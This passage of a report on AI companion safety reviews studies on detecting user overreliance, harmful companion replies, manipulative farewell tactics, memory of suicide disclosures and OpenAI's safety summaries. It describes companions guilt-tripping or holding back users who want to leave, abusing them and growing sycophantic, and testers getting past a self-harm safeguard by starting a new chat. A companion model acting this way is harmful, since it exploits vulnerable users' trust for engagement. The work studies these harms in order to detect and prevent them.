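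These are not stages that every user passes through. If a companion insults a user in their first session and the user is hurt, that is relational harm without reliance. A widower who tells his companion about his grief is suffering, but the relationship did not cause it, so Nguyen and colleagues would not count it as relational harm.

The hardest distinction to draw is between overreliance and harm. Nguyen and colleagues list loss of autonomy as a harm, but they also include reduced autonomy in their definition of overreliance. Under Knox and colleagues' stricter definition, a companion harms someone only if that person is worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. A chat log can't show what would have happened in either case, so a detector that reads only the log can at best find apparent harm.

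Detection systems should treat signs of overreliance in the user's behaviour separately from faults in the companion's. A user who writes "You're the only one who understands me" may be showing a sign of overreliance. That message calls for a good reply and perhaps some attention to whether the user keeps saying it. If the companion answers "Then you don't need anyone else", that is a fault even if the user is perfectly well, and software can block the answer before the user reads it.

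### Overreliance in donated conversations

The most detailed evidence on the user's side comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who first used earlier research to list 14 behaviours that a reader can recognise in a chat. These include treating the AI as a real companion, letting it judge whether one's feelings are justified, and becoming distressed when it steps out of its usual role. A separate list covers 35 harms, including sadness, undermined confidence and isolation.

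The conversations came from an earlier survey of 303 adults who used Character.AI or Replika, some of whom had agreed to donate their chats. After excluding people who had supplied only screenshots, the researchers had 155 transcripts. They removed 41 that were entirely role-play, because a fictional character's lines may reveal nothing about the person typing them, which left 114 transcripts from 110 people. Three to five team members independently labelled each transcript, and a label counted only if a majority agreed on it.

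At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 1,243 of the 12,726 user turns (9.8%). Five transcripts accounted for 60.7% of those turns. The researchers found observable harm in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

The 63.2% figure does not measure the share of users who were overreliant. The two most common labels, sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, made up 62% of all labels. The example given for the first is a user who says that their parents have been fighting and that it has been really hard, which people tell companions without being overreliant in any ordinary sense. The behaviours closest to compulsive or exclusive use were far rarer. Users called the AI uniquely understanding or irreplaceable in five transcripts, said it reduced their need for other people in five, and described trouble stopping in one.

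The harm figure needs similar care. One woman became upset when her companion encouraged her to see a therapist, because she could not afford one. Another felt bad after a conversation made her realise she should not have mocked her boyfriend's interests. The researchers classify both as negative emotions under relational harm, but the companion gave reasonable advice in the first case and may have done some good in the second. More worryingly, one user felt guilty for not making more time for her companion, and another said she would hold hers responsible if her relationship ended badly.

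Some of the overlap between behaviours and harms also comes from the labels themselves. "Emotional dependence" is listed as a behaviour and "dependency" as a harm, and the two occurred together 11 times. This is weak evidence that one leads to the other, because their definitions describe much the same thing.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether open models, which anyone can download and run, could apply the behaviour labels. They built a separate detector for each behaviour by giving a model the behaviour's definition and, in some versions, a few labelled examples. The model read the target message and up to five messages on either side of it. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and prompt met the researchers' standard, which included an F1 score of at least 0.70.

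These detectors would do worse in a live product. A companion has to respond before it can read the next five messages. The researchers also chose the best combination for each behaviour using the same data they used to score it. Most importantly, the target behaviour appeared in one in five test messages, far more often than in real chats.

In emotional deference, the user gives the AI authority over important personal judgements. The best detector of this behaviour had an F1 of 0.93, but the behaviour appeared in only 87 of the 12,726 user turns. If the detector's sensitivity and positive predictive value were both 93% in the test, only about 27% of its alarms would be correct at the behaviour's natural rate. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers deliberately chose easily confused behaviours for half of the negative examples.

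No combination detected any cases of the remaining two behaviours, saying that one needs other people less and returning compulsively, though there were only six examples of the two combined. Both are among the clearest signs of overreliance, so missing them is more serious than it looks from a result of 12 out of 14. A company might detect compulsive use more easily from its records of when people open the app than from what they write.

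### Why recurring patterns matter

Nguyen and colleagues want companies to intervene when these behaviours recur and combine, rather than in response to a single message. In their data, no single behaviour consistently led to harm. A system that flagged every transcript in which a user treated the AI as a genuine companion would have flagged half of them. That behaviour is more informative if the same user also lets the AI make personal decisions and has stopped confiding in anyone else.

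The researchers suggest mild interventions that depend on the pattern detected. If a user keeps asking the companion to decide things, it could ask for the user's own view before offering one. If a user starts to describe it as their only support, it could encourage them to think about who else might help. If the companion's behaviour repeatedly distresses a user, the app could point out that the companion's memory and personality may change. The researchers also argue that a company needs stronger evidence for more intrusive actions, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one.

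This is sensible advice, but the study offers little direct support for it. Among the 63 people whose files had usable timestamps, the median chat history spanned a tenth of a day. Most of these histories are too short to show a pattern developing, let alone getting worse. The researchers also could not tell whether the behaviours led to the harms, or see harm that users never mentioned.

The study also cannot show how common overreliance is. People who donate intimate conversations may differ from people who refuse. All the donors were English-speaking adults, so the results provide no evidence about teenagers. Even if the 114 transcripts were a random sample, 12 cases of harm would be compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 17%.

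### Faults in the companion's replies

A companion's harmful behaviour is easier to study because it appears in the companion's own messages. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 35,390 excerpts of Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023, and identified harmful behaviour in 29.3% of them. People tend to post the conversations that struck them, so this is not the rate in everyday use.

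Zhang and colleagues sorted the harmful behaviour they found into 13 types. They assigned the AI one of four roles (perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler), depending on whether it started the harmful exchange and how far it took part. The roles are useful for choosing a remedy, because a companion that insults people unprompted needs a different fix from one that goes along with a user's plan to get drunk.

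Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, turned the 13 behaviours into definitions that a classifier can use, summarised here.

| Behaviour | What the companion does |
|---|---|
| Disregard | Dismisses the user's feelings, distress or boundaries |
| Control | Gives orders, makes threats or restricts the user's choices |
| Manipulation | Influences the user covertly, for instance through guilt, deception or pressure to spend money |
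| Infidelity | Acts in a way the user could experience as cheating, such as declaring love for someone else |
| Sexual misconduct | Makes unwanted advances, persists after a refusal, produces sexually explicit or exploitative material, or has sexual conversations involving minors |
| Verbal abuse | Insults, humiliates or bullies someone |
| Hate speech | Demeans people because of their race, religion, disability or another characteristic |
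| Physical aggression | Acts out or encourages violence |
| Antisocial behaviour | Encourages or assists crimes such as theft and arson |
| Substance abuse | Encourages or glamorises harmful use of drugs or alcohol |
| Self-harm and suicide | Encourages self-harm, or fails to respond safely to a crisis |
| Misinformation | Gives false information, including about its own sentience or abilities |
| Privacy violations | Seeks or exploits sensitive information without consent |

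Most guard models screen for harms that any chatbot might cause, such as hate speech. They have little training on the first four behaviours in the table, which depend on the relationship between the user and the companion. Infidelity, for example, makes sense only if the two are supposed to be a couple.

Liao and colleagues built CompanionGuard to fill this gap. Its training data comes from CompanionEval, a benchmark in which a language model plays a user and tries to draw out harmful replies from a companion. Another language model, acting as judge, identifies any harmful replies. The researchers then make two training examples from each conversation that contains one. The first example ends with the companion's last reply before the harm and is labelled "safe". The second ends with the first harmful reply and is labelled "unsafe", along with the type of harm. If the companion's first reply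 is harmful, there is only an unsafe example.

The two examples differ by a single exchange, so the classifier has to learn what changed. A classifier trained only on whole conversations could learn to associate harm with the tense but acceptable messages that often precede it. Liao and colleagues tested this by training a second version on full conversations. It wrongly flagged 46% of safe replies, compared with 27% for the version trained on the first offending turn.

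Their main measure is macro-F1. For a single category, F1 combines positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the categories, here 14 (the 13 harms plus "safe"), on a scale from 0 to 100. Every category counts equally, however rare it is. A classifier that scored 90 on seven categories and 0 on the other seven would have a macro-F1 of 45, even if almost every conversation belonged to the first seven.

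CompanionGuard scored 68.3, while the best general guard model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, scored 37.4 when given the same definitions. But much of CompanionGuard's advantage over general-purpose models comes from naming the type of harm. On the simpler question of whether a reply was safe or unsafe, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna came close without special training, with a slightly higher F1 than CompanionGuard (79 against 77) but lower accuracy (68% against 74%). CompanionGuard was also weak on the subtler behaviours, with an F1 of 46 for manipulation and 24 for disregard.

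A false alarm on 27% of safe replies would make a companion almost unusable if the software blocked every reply it flagged. Ordinary conversation may produce fewer false alarms, since many of the safe examples came from just before a failure. But CompanionGuard's macro-F1 fell to 19.1 on CompanionHarm, a set of 1,391 real companion dialogues. It correctly labelled 73.5% of them as safe or unsafe, compared with 69.8% for a program that called everything safe.

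### What other tests of detectors add

CompanionGuard did better on a second set of real conversations, with a macro-F1 of 41.5. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) compiled these 2,123 Replika excerpts from Reddit, labelled each with one of eight harms or "no harm", and used them to compare 20 language models as detectors. The best model, GPT-4o, chose the right label about 86% of the time and the worst 26%.

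All 20 models struggled to identify manipulation, and the best reached a positive predictive value of 75%. They raised false alarms on between 3% and 90% of harmless conversations. Mistral-medium-3, which had the 90% rate, was right every time it classified a conversation as harmless, because it rarely did so. A company that chose a detector on that score alone could end up with the one that raises the most false alarms.

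The labels are open to question. A single person assigned them, then revised them after seeing the models' answers, which may make the models look more accurate than they are. About 48% of the excerpts are labelled as sexual behaviour, and under the instructions that label covers sexual conversations that the user enjoyed. A detector that classifies such a conversation as safe is therefore marked wrong.

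*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIELD, a system that takes much less work to build. It is an existing language model instructed to check for five problems: emotional over-attachment, boundary violations, unethical role-play, manipulative engagement and encouragement of social isolation. If it finds one, it responds with a warning. SHIELD needs no training, so a small company could add something similar in a day or two.

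SHIELD caught 38 of 64 inappropriate replies, a sensitivity of 59%, and wrongly flagged 5% of the appropriate ones. Llama Guard 4, Meta's general safety classifier, caught none of the 64. SHIELD caught twice as many inappropriate replies when given full definitions of the five problems as when given only their names.

About 63% of SHIELD's alarms were correct, but the researchers generated the test prompts with language models and designed many of them to provoke bad replies. If only 1% of a companion's replies were inappropriate, about one alarm in ten would be correct. The test used single exchanges, labelled by one psychotherapist. A single exchange can show a companion claiming to have feelings but not a user becoming isolated, so SHIELD's results are evidence about the companion's conduct, not about overreliance.

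### Pressure to stay

Manipulation is hard to detect in general, but one form happens at a predictable moment, when users say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how companions respond to these farewells. Across three sets of conversations, 11% to 23% included a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

The researchers then audited six popular apps. A language model wrote the user's side of a short conversation, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a scripted goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.AI, 31% for Replika and 59% for PolyBuzz, with Chai the lowest of the five and PolyBuzz the highest.

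The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, pressed the user to answer a question, or hinted at something the user would miss. In some, the companion acted out holding the user back, and a few ignored the goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing product run by a public benefit corporation, never used these tactics. Companions can therefore be built without manipulative farewells. The audit does not show whether the other companies intended them or the models picked them up from training data.

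To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell did. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages after the neutral farewell, and 3.60 when the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left.

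Curiosity led people to send more messages when the companion hinted that it had more to say, and anger did so after every tactic. Enjoyment did not explain the increase. In a sample of participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, so a company would be wrong to count the extra messages as a sign of satisfaction.

Guilt did not explain the effect either, but these people had known the companion for only 15 minutes, and long-term users may react differently. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. They attribute the problem to the relationship having no natural end. They also mention a gentler design from the 1990s, in which some Tamagotchis (virtual pets that children looked after) eventually found a partner and moved away, so the child could stop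 without the pet dying.

Farewells are a good place for developers to start looking for harmful companion behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues found them with a list of 60 common expressions. A classifier then only needs to judge whether the companion's next reply lets the user leave, as "Take care, talk soon" does. But if the user has just disclosed suicidal thoughts, asking them to stay for a moment may be right.

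### Role-play, attachment and surveillance

Role-play makes all of these labels harder to apply. One harmless excerpt in AICompanionBench shows a man dragging the user's character away screaming, and some models labelled it physical aggression. Nguyen and colleagues avoided the problem by removing pure role-play by hand, which eliminated more than a quarter of their transcripts. A deployed detector would have to do this sorting itself, and the distinction is not always clear, since one of the 12 cases of harm in their study involves a fictional break-up.

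A partial answer is to judge the companion by its effect on the real person, whatever is happening in the story. If the user writes "stop" or "I have to go to bed" and the companion carries on in character, that is a fault in any genre. One of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested was a role-play in which the companion grabbed the user's arm, and it still delayed people who wanted to leave. This approach works less well for the user's own messages. "I can't live without you" may be a line of dialogue, a confession or both, and a detector often cannot distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to limit the response to something mild, such as a question asked out of character.

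Some users object, with some reason, that researchers are treating attachment as an illness. A list of warning signs that includes sharing one's private life would cover most friendships, and any threshold reflects someone's opinion about how people should seek comfort. Ben-Zion and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions came from a mostly male, European team with backgrounds in psychiatry and neuroscience, and that society has not agreed on proper boundaries for AI companions. A mistaken intervention can also harm users, especially those who have few people to talk to.

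Nguyen and colleagues reply that their labels are not diagnoses, and that separating reliance from harm allows a company to leave a happy, attached user alone. This is persuasive as long as companies respect the distinction, which a product would not do if it reported a single "overreliance score" that counted telling a companion about a bad day towards the same total as being unable to stop using it. Nguyen and colleagues advise against such a score and want users to have a say in setting the thresholds.

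The privacy objection is harder to answer. A company needs months of intimate records to notice growing dependence, and it could use the same records to identify the customers least able to leave, which is valuable information for anyone selling subscriptions. Nguyen and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, telling users about the monitoring and giving them control over it. They also warn against reusing the results for personalisation or engagement. Their detectors ran on local machines, so no outside AI provider received the chats. But local processing does not stop a company from misusing its own data, and users would have to trust the company or rely on a regulator to check.

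Monitoring the companion is much less intrusive than detecting overreliance, which requires a record of the user's history. Software can check a reply for manipulation or control before sending it, and block it if necessary, without keeping any record of the user.

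## Remembering past disclosures across sessions

Software that checks each reply and then discards it can't consider anything the user said last month, such as mentioning a past suicide attempt, which is one of the most reliable indicators of future risk. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, most AI systems also have no way to ask about such history that is safe and complies with US health privacy law.

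Remembering past disclosures can help a companion interpret what a user asks. Someone who asks how to find a new home for their dog is probably moving, but if they described a suicide attempt a few weeks ago, the same question is a good reason to ask how they are. Memory would not make a companion good at predicting suicide, since even algorithms that work from health records are poor at it.

Common Sense Media's *Claude* assessed the risks of Anthropic's chatbot as it stood in early 2026. When testers gave clear signs of suicidal ideation, Claude refused to tell them about harmful substances. When they asked again in a new chat, without that context, Claude answered in detail. Turning on its memory features did not solve the problem, because Claude remembered some facts from earlier sessions but had gaps on safety topics.

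### Four kinds of memory

The text that the software assembles for each reply has to fit in the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can process at once. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) explains that longer-term memory is stored in separate files. These files can serve different purposes.

| Kind | Purpose | Content | Lifetime | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
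| Context window | Producing the next reply | The current conversation, the system prompt and anything the software adds | The software rebuilds it for each reply | The user sees the chat but normally not the rest |
| Personalisation memory | Making replies fit the user | Preferences, people, plans and past events | Until the user or the software changes it | The company, and the user in part |
| Safety record | Recognising serious danger | Brief facts about earlier risk | Limited, though OpenAI does not specify how long for its version | The company's safety systems; OpenAI documents no way for users to view it |
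| Clinical record | Treatment and professional accountability | Assessments, diagnoses, treatment and safety plans | Usually years, under legal rules | The clinicians involved and normally the patient |

The sentence "I tried to kill myself two years ago" could end up in all four. Clinicians use it in a clinical record to guide treatment, and confidentiality rules restrict who sees it. A personalisation memory stores it alongside details such as the user's favourite films, and the software may retrieve it when the user asks for a birthday poem.

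Health-care products tend to keep remembered personal details separate from health records. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* describes Polaris (2026), a system that talks to patients over several calls. It remembers personal details, such as a man's hope of living to see his daughter's wedding, but stores them outside the electronic health record. OpenAI turns off its newer form of memory by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that its contract for handling patient data does not cover this feature, and that staff should not enter patients' health information while using it.

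### How a disclosure becomes a memory

A memory system has to select information, condense it, store it, retrieve it, update it and eventually delete it. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, built one that resembles what outsiders have inferred about memory in commercial chatbots. At the end of each session, their assistant could add or remove facts about the user. A filter then admitted only approved kinds of fact, which excluded passing remarks.

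People often mention a past suicide attempt in passing, so a strict memory filter could discard a critical disclosure. Loosening the filter could lead the system to save a line from a role-play as a fact about the user.

Summaries lose detail. *MACBT* (2026) tested memory in a system that supports cognitive behavioural therapy. On a scale from 0 to 3, a generic summary of earlier sessions raised the continuity score from 0.87 to 1.48, while a structured record of the patient's distorted thoughts and the techniques that had helped raised it to 2.38. Summaries can also contain errors. When Min and colleagues used Llama 3.3, an older open model, to extract facts from real chat histories, human checkers judged about 84% of a sample to be faithful. An error about a favourite film hardly matters, but software that records a brother's suicide attempt as the user's own gives the user a false history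 of the strongest risk indicator.

Each stored entry needs a date, because an undated entry such as "the user feels suicidal" will seem current indefinitely. Min and colleagues' system dated every entry so that the assistant could work out how much time had passed. New entries also need checking against old ones. According to *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), contradictions build up unnoticed in systems that skip this check. The paper's system, MOSAIC, looks for conflicts when it saves a fact, then updates or deletes the incorrect entry.

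Retrieval is harder for safety than for ordinary conversation. The context window has room for only a few memories. Min and colleagues allowed 6,144 tokens (fragments of text) and filled the space with a core profile, then summaries of recent sessions, then notes on particular topics. Many systems choose memories by their similarity to the new message. This works when a user mentions an exam they talked about yesterday. But if a user who once disclosed a suicide attempt asks about rehoming a dog, the search may miss the disclosure because the two messages are not similar. A safety record therefore needs its own route into the context window, which is a practical reason to keep it separate from personalisation.

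### Facts that go out of date

Older memory benchmarks mostly tested whether a system could find a fact in a long history. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it could tell that a fact no longer held. In one of its examples, a user says that they cycle to work and, months later, that they have broken a leg. The user never says that they have stopped cycling, so the system has to infer it.

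The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, buried in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each scenario was tested in three ways. In the cycling scenario, for example, the models were asked directly whether the user still cycled, given a request that assumed so ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"), and asked for a commuting plan with no mention of bicycles or injuries. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models tested in May 2026, with 55.2% overall.

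| Test of Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same fact has changed | A change elsewhere makes the fact outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the old fact | 92% | 69% |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| Ordinary request that depends on the new situation | 71% | 55% |

Gemini could usually recognise an outdated fact when asked about it, but it often went along with requests that assumed the fact was still true. Newer models may do better, but a companion with this weakness could encourage a lonely user to phone a brother whose funeral they had described a month earlier.

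Adding a memory store did not reliably help. Chao and colleagues tried five existing memory systems with GPT-4o mini, a small model that scored 8.7% without one. Only LightMem raised the score, to 17.8%. When new information arrived, LightMem found the corresponding old entry 60.5% of the time, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old entries for an update and otherwise kept both versions.

Chao and colleagues then built CUPMem. As soon as new information arrives, it decides whether to keep each related memory, replace it, or mark it as outdated or uncertain. With the same small model, it scored 68.0%. Much of the gain came from rejecting requests based on outdated assumptions. On ordinary requests, the test closest to companion use, it scored only 32% and 43% on the two types of change. These scores were well above those of the small model alone but below Gemini's.

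Leaving an outdated fact in the store can cause wrong answers even if the correct fact is beside it. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two small open models four numbered statements at a time and told them that later statements replaced earlier ones. When the four were the latest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered every question correctly. When the researchers swapped one unrelated statement for an obsolete version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for the larger and newer Qwen3.

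This result probably overstates the problem for companions, because the obsolete statements often matched common knowledge, such as the real author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the "updates" contradicted it. A model has no prior knowledge of whether a particular user still lives with her sister. Still, the experiment supports removing or clearly marking old facts instead of relying on the model to choose the current ones.

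A companion also has to notice when a user is recovering. Min and colleagues tested this with 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each, using personas based on the donated chat histories of 22 people. In two-thirds of the simulations, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal ideation, self-harm or anxiety. In half of those, the user later brought the crisis up again. The researchers judged whether the assistant's advice suited the user's stage of recovery.

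When users did not mention the crisis again, about 21% of the assistant's advice was premature, such as urging long-term plans on someone who was still struggling to calm down. The share was 15% when users returned to the subject. Among users who were ready for longer-term support, 42% of the advice after an anxiety crisis still addressed the immediate crisis, compared with 26% after suicidal ideation.

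The assistants most often failed to follow up and to help plan next steps. In simulations where the crisis wasn't mentioned again, 59% of the relevant sessions about suicidal ideation lacked support that clinicians expected. These results show that access to a user's history doesn't guarantee follow-up, but they can't show whether memory made the timing better or worse, because every assistant in the study had a memory.

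### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries, short factual notes that record only signs of danger from earlier conversations so that ChatGPT can consider them in later ones. A model trained specifically for safety reasoning writes the notes, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps it for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context it should draw on and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

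The narrow scope protects most users from having a note, but it may also exclude useful history. Someone who calmly mentions a suicide attempt from years ago might not meet the threshold, even though the attempt is relevant to their risk. OpenAI has not said how it handles such cases.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses across separate conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the rates before or after the change. If these are relative gains, a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 28%, which would leave most responses unsafe, or from 70% to 97%, which would make nearly all of them safe.

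Because the safe-response rate after the change cannot exceed 100%, the rate before it was at most 72% for self-harm and 66% for harm to others on these deliberately difficult tests. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the maximums were 61% and 48%. OpenAI also did not report the number of test conversations or how often the system wrote a note about someone who was not at risk.

Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score matters more, because a note can be highly relevant and wrong. But the average doesn't show how serious the errors were. Two-thirds of the notes could have had small errors and scored 4, while the rest scored 5. If the scale starts at 1, five-sixths could instead have been perfect and one-sixth completely wrong, which would be much worse for the people those notes were about.

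OpenAI also compared everyday chats with and without safety summaries and found no meaningful difference in user preference. This is good evidence that the summaries don't make ordinary conversation worse, but weaker evidence about the people most likely to notice them, such as a recovered user who asks an innocent question about medication.

### One user over three sessions

Suppose a user named Dana tells her AI companion in March that she attempted suicide two years ago and that her nights have been bad again since a break-up. Five weeks later, in a new chat, she asks how to write a simple will and find a new home for her dog. By November she is well, has a therapist and has just bought a flat. She asks for help updating the will.

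| Memory | April: the will and the dog | November: the flat |
|---|---|---|
| None | Helps with both and asks nothing | Helps with the will |
| Full | Can connect the request to the attempt, if the software retrieves it | Helps, but may bring up the attempt or treat the will as a warning sign |
| Expiring safety note | Helps, and asks how she has been since March | Helps with the will, because the note has expired |

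Without memory, the companion misses a reason for concern in April. With full memory, it has the most information in both sessions, including about the therapist and the flat. Full memory would work best for a model that weighed everything correctly, but the *STALE* results suggest that a real model may fail to connect the new facts with the old ones.

The expiring note does well here partly because its lifetime suits the example. A 30-day note would have expired before Dana asked about the dog, and a one-year note would still be there in November. Evidence of recovery could guide expiry better than a fixed date alone. To score their simulations, Min and colleagues moved a user one stage towards recovery after two separate messages showing improvement, and back to the acute stage after any new crisis. A safety note could follow a similar rule, with a final deletion date in case the user never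 mentions the subject again.

The wording of a stored note also affects how long it stays accurate. "In March, Dana said that she had attempted suicide two years earlier and that her nights were bad again" will still be true in November, while "Dana is high-risk" may no longer be, and a reader couldn't tell from the note. Letting a note expire loses useful information even when the timing is right, because Dana's attempt remains relevant to her long-term risk. The loss is acceptable because she can mention the attempt again, and because a companion that responded to every practical question with concern would be hard for her to use.

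### The case against remembering

Saltz and Leibowicz warn that memory can also harm users by sustaining delusions from one conversation to the next. If a user believes that the neighbours are spying on them and the software saves this as a fact, every later session may start from the delusion. Opening a new chat with no memory let Common Sense Media's testers get around a safeguard, but it would at least give this user a reply that did not begin by agreeing with the delusion.

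Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, describe a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. They want developers to recognise when persistent memory and personalisation do more harm than good. Their article is a viewpoint, and its cases do not separate the effect of memory from that of long conversations. But Min and colleagues cite two studies in which models became more sycophantic (readier to agree with the user) when they had more conversational context.

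Memory may also make users more dependent on a companion. A companion that remembers a user's sister, job and hardest times is better company than one that starts again each session, and may be harder to give up. Saltz and Leibowicz say that memory can create dependency by deepening what they call pseudo-relationships. This is mainly an argument against rich personalisation. A dated note about a suicide attempt does little to make a companion more appealing, so a company could limit personal memory for a vulnerable user and still keep the note.

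A safety note can keep marking a user as at risk after they have recovered, and clinicians already worry about "high-risk" labels that outlast the crisis. Stored history may also affect both the chatbot's tone and whether parents are alerted. In tests of ChatGPT's teen mode, the Youth AI Safety Institute received parental alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

Remembering disclosures may lead people to disclose less. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, many already hide suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she had kept from her therapist. If users learn that a chatbot keeps a record of what they confide, some will stop confiding in it, and the safety system will lose the information it depends on. Nobody has established how large this effect would be. Keeping the record secret might preserve disclosure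 for a while, but it would exploit people's trust when they are most vulnerable.

### Consent, inspection and deletion

ChatGPT users can't opt out of safety summaries. According to OpenAI, turning off memory or using a temporary chat does not disable the limited use of safety context in rare, high-risk situations. This is defensible, since a suicidal user might turn the safeguard off when they most need it. But it means users get notice rather than a meaningful chance to consent, and few people read a help page before they confide in a chatbot.

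A bigger problem is that OpenAI's help pages describe no way for users to view or correct their safety summaries. Users can do both with a summary of their personalisation memory, although OpenAI says that it may omit details. If a safety summary records someone's short story as a real attempt, that person has no documented way to find the mistake, and the factuality score shows that mistakes occur.

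Claude, by contrast, lets users read, edit or delete any part of their profile. Common Sense Media praised this transparency but pointed out that teenagers could delete information about their age or sensitive conversations and then receive less restricted answers. Users need some control to correct errors in their profile, but complete control can let them defeat a safeguard.

To remove a disclosure from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any other copy, such as one in an uploaded file. Deleting the chat may not delete a memory saved from it, and telling ChatGPT "Don't mention this again" does not delete the source. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. According to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleted chats should also be removed within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already removed identifying details from them or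 must keep them for security or legal reasons. The help pages do not explain whether deleting a chat also deletes a safety summary based on it.

Turning off memory does not stop OpenAI from training on a user's chats either. A separate setting controls training and is on by default for personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Common Sense Media reports that Anthropic has extended its retention period from 30 days to as long as five years. Human staff may also see disclosures; the Pulitzer Center describes an OpenAI team that reads disturbing chats. Saltz and Leibowicz found that none of the main chatbots offers protection equivalent to US health privacy law.

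*We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* (Joshi, 2025) proposes letting users divide a chatbot's memory by purpose. For example, a user could tell the chatbot to use health conversations only for health advice and never for work, which would prevent it from mentioning a disability in an email to the user's employer. Joshi, a fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, found that this kind of control was not yet available. ChatGPT's account of what it remembered did not fully match its list of saved memories, and it did not reliably follow a preference that it had saved several times.

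Purpose limits would also restrain companies from exploiting intimate records for profit. Bogen warns in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that personalised AI may repeat social media's mistakes. More radically, users could hold their own memory and grant each service narrow access that they can withdraw. That would suit preferences and personal history, but a user in crisis could also withdraw access to the safety note.

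For safety notes, a better compromise would be to let users see the note and attach a correction, but not delete it immediately. Dana could add "I'm in treatment and feeling much better", and the model would receive both statements until the note expired. A user in danger could write the same thing untruthfully, so the companion should consider the correction when choosing its next question but remain cautious. Companies could test this design against hidden notes and publish how often each design misses a person at risk or burdens someone who is well.

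## Deciding what to answer and what to refuse

A companion that has noticed signs of danger, or has a note of an earlier disclosure, still has to choose its next reply. If two people ask for help with a farewell letter, one may be dying of cancer and the other planning suicide. Helping both or refusing both would be the wrong response to one of them.

### Two meanings of calibration

A risk estimate is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so about 20% of the conversations that a classifier scores at 20% should involve real risk. A response is calibrated if it is proportionate to the risk. A companion should respond to a remark about a bad week with a kind question, and to a suicide plan by talking directly with the user about staying safe tonight.

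A classifier can have the first kind of calibration without being able to tell cases apart. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A classifier that gave every user a score of 0.15% would be well calibrated but useless, because it wouldn't identify which users were at risk. The chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested had the opposite fault. They ranked psychiatric cases sensibly but rated most of those in the middle as too urgent.

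Calibration can also disappear when a classifier moves from the laboratory to a live service. Suppose that half the examples in a test set are real cases, and that 90% of the messages with a certain score are real. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a case is real = odds before seeing the message × strength of the evidence

In the test set the odds beforehand are 1 to 1, so a score of 90% means the evidence multiplies the odds by 9. On a service where 0.15% of users are at risk, the odds beforehand are about 0.0015 to 1. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 0.0135 to 1, or a probability of about 1.3%. A company that still read the score as 90% would treat about 75 people as 90% likely to be at risk for each one who was.

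A proportionate response depends on this probability and on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the risk is real, *B* the good that a response does if it is, and *C* the harm that it does if it isn't. The response is worth making when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If asking someone directly about suicide does 99 times as much good when they need it as harm when they don't, the companion should ask whenever the probability exceeds 1%. If alerting the user's family does as much good when it is warranted as harm when it isn't, the threshold is 50%. Nobody can measure *B* and *C* this precisely, but the formula shows why the same level of suspicion can justify asking the user but not alerting their family. The threshold is only useful if *p* is roughly right, which is how the two meanings connect.

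Chatbots normally reply according to tendencies learned in training, without first making this calculation. Developers test how proportionate those tendencies are.

### Refusing, helping and pulling back

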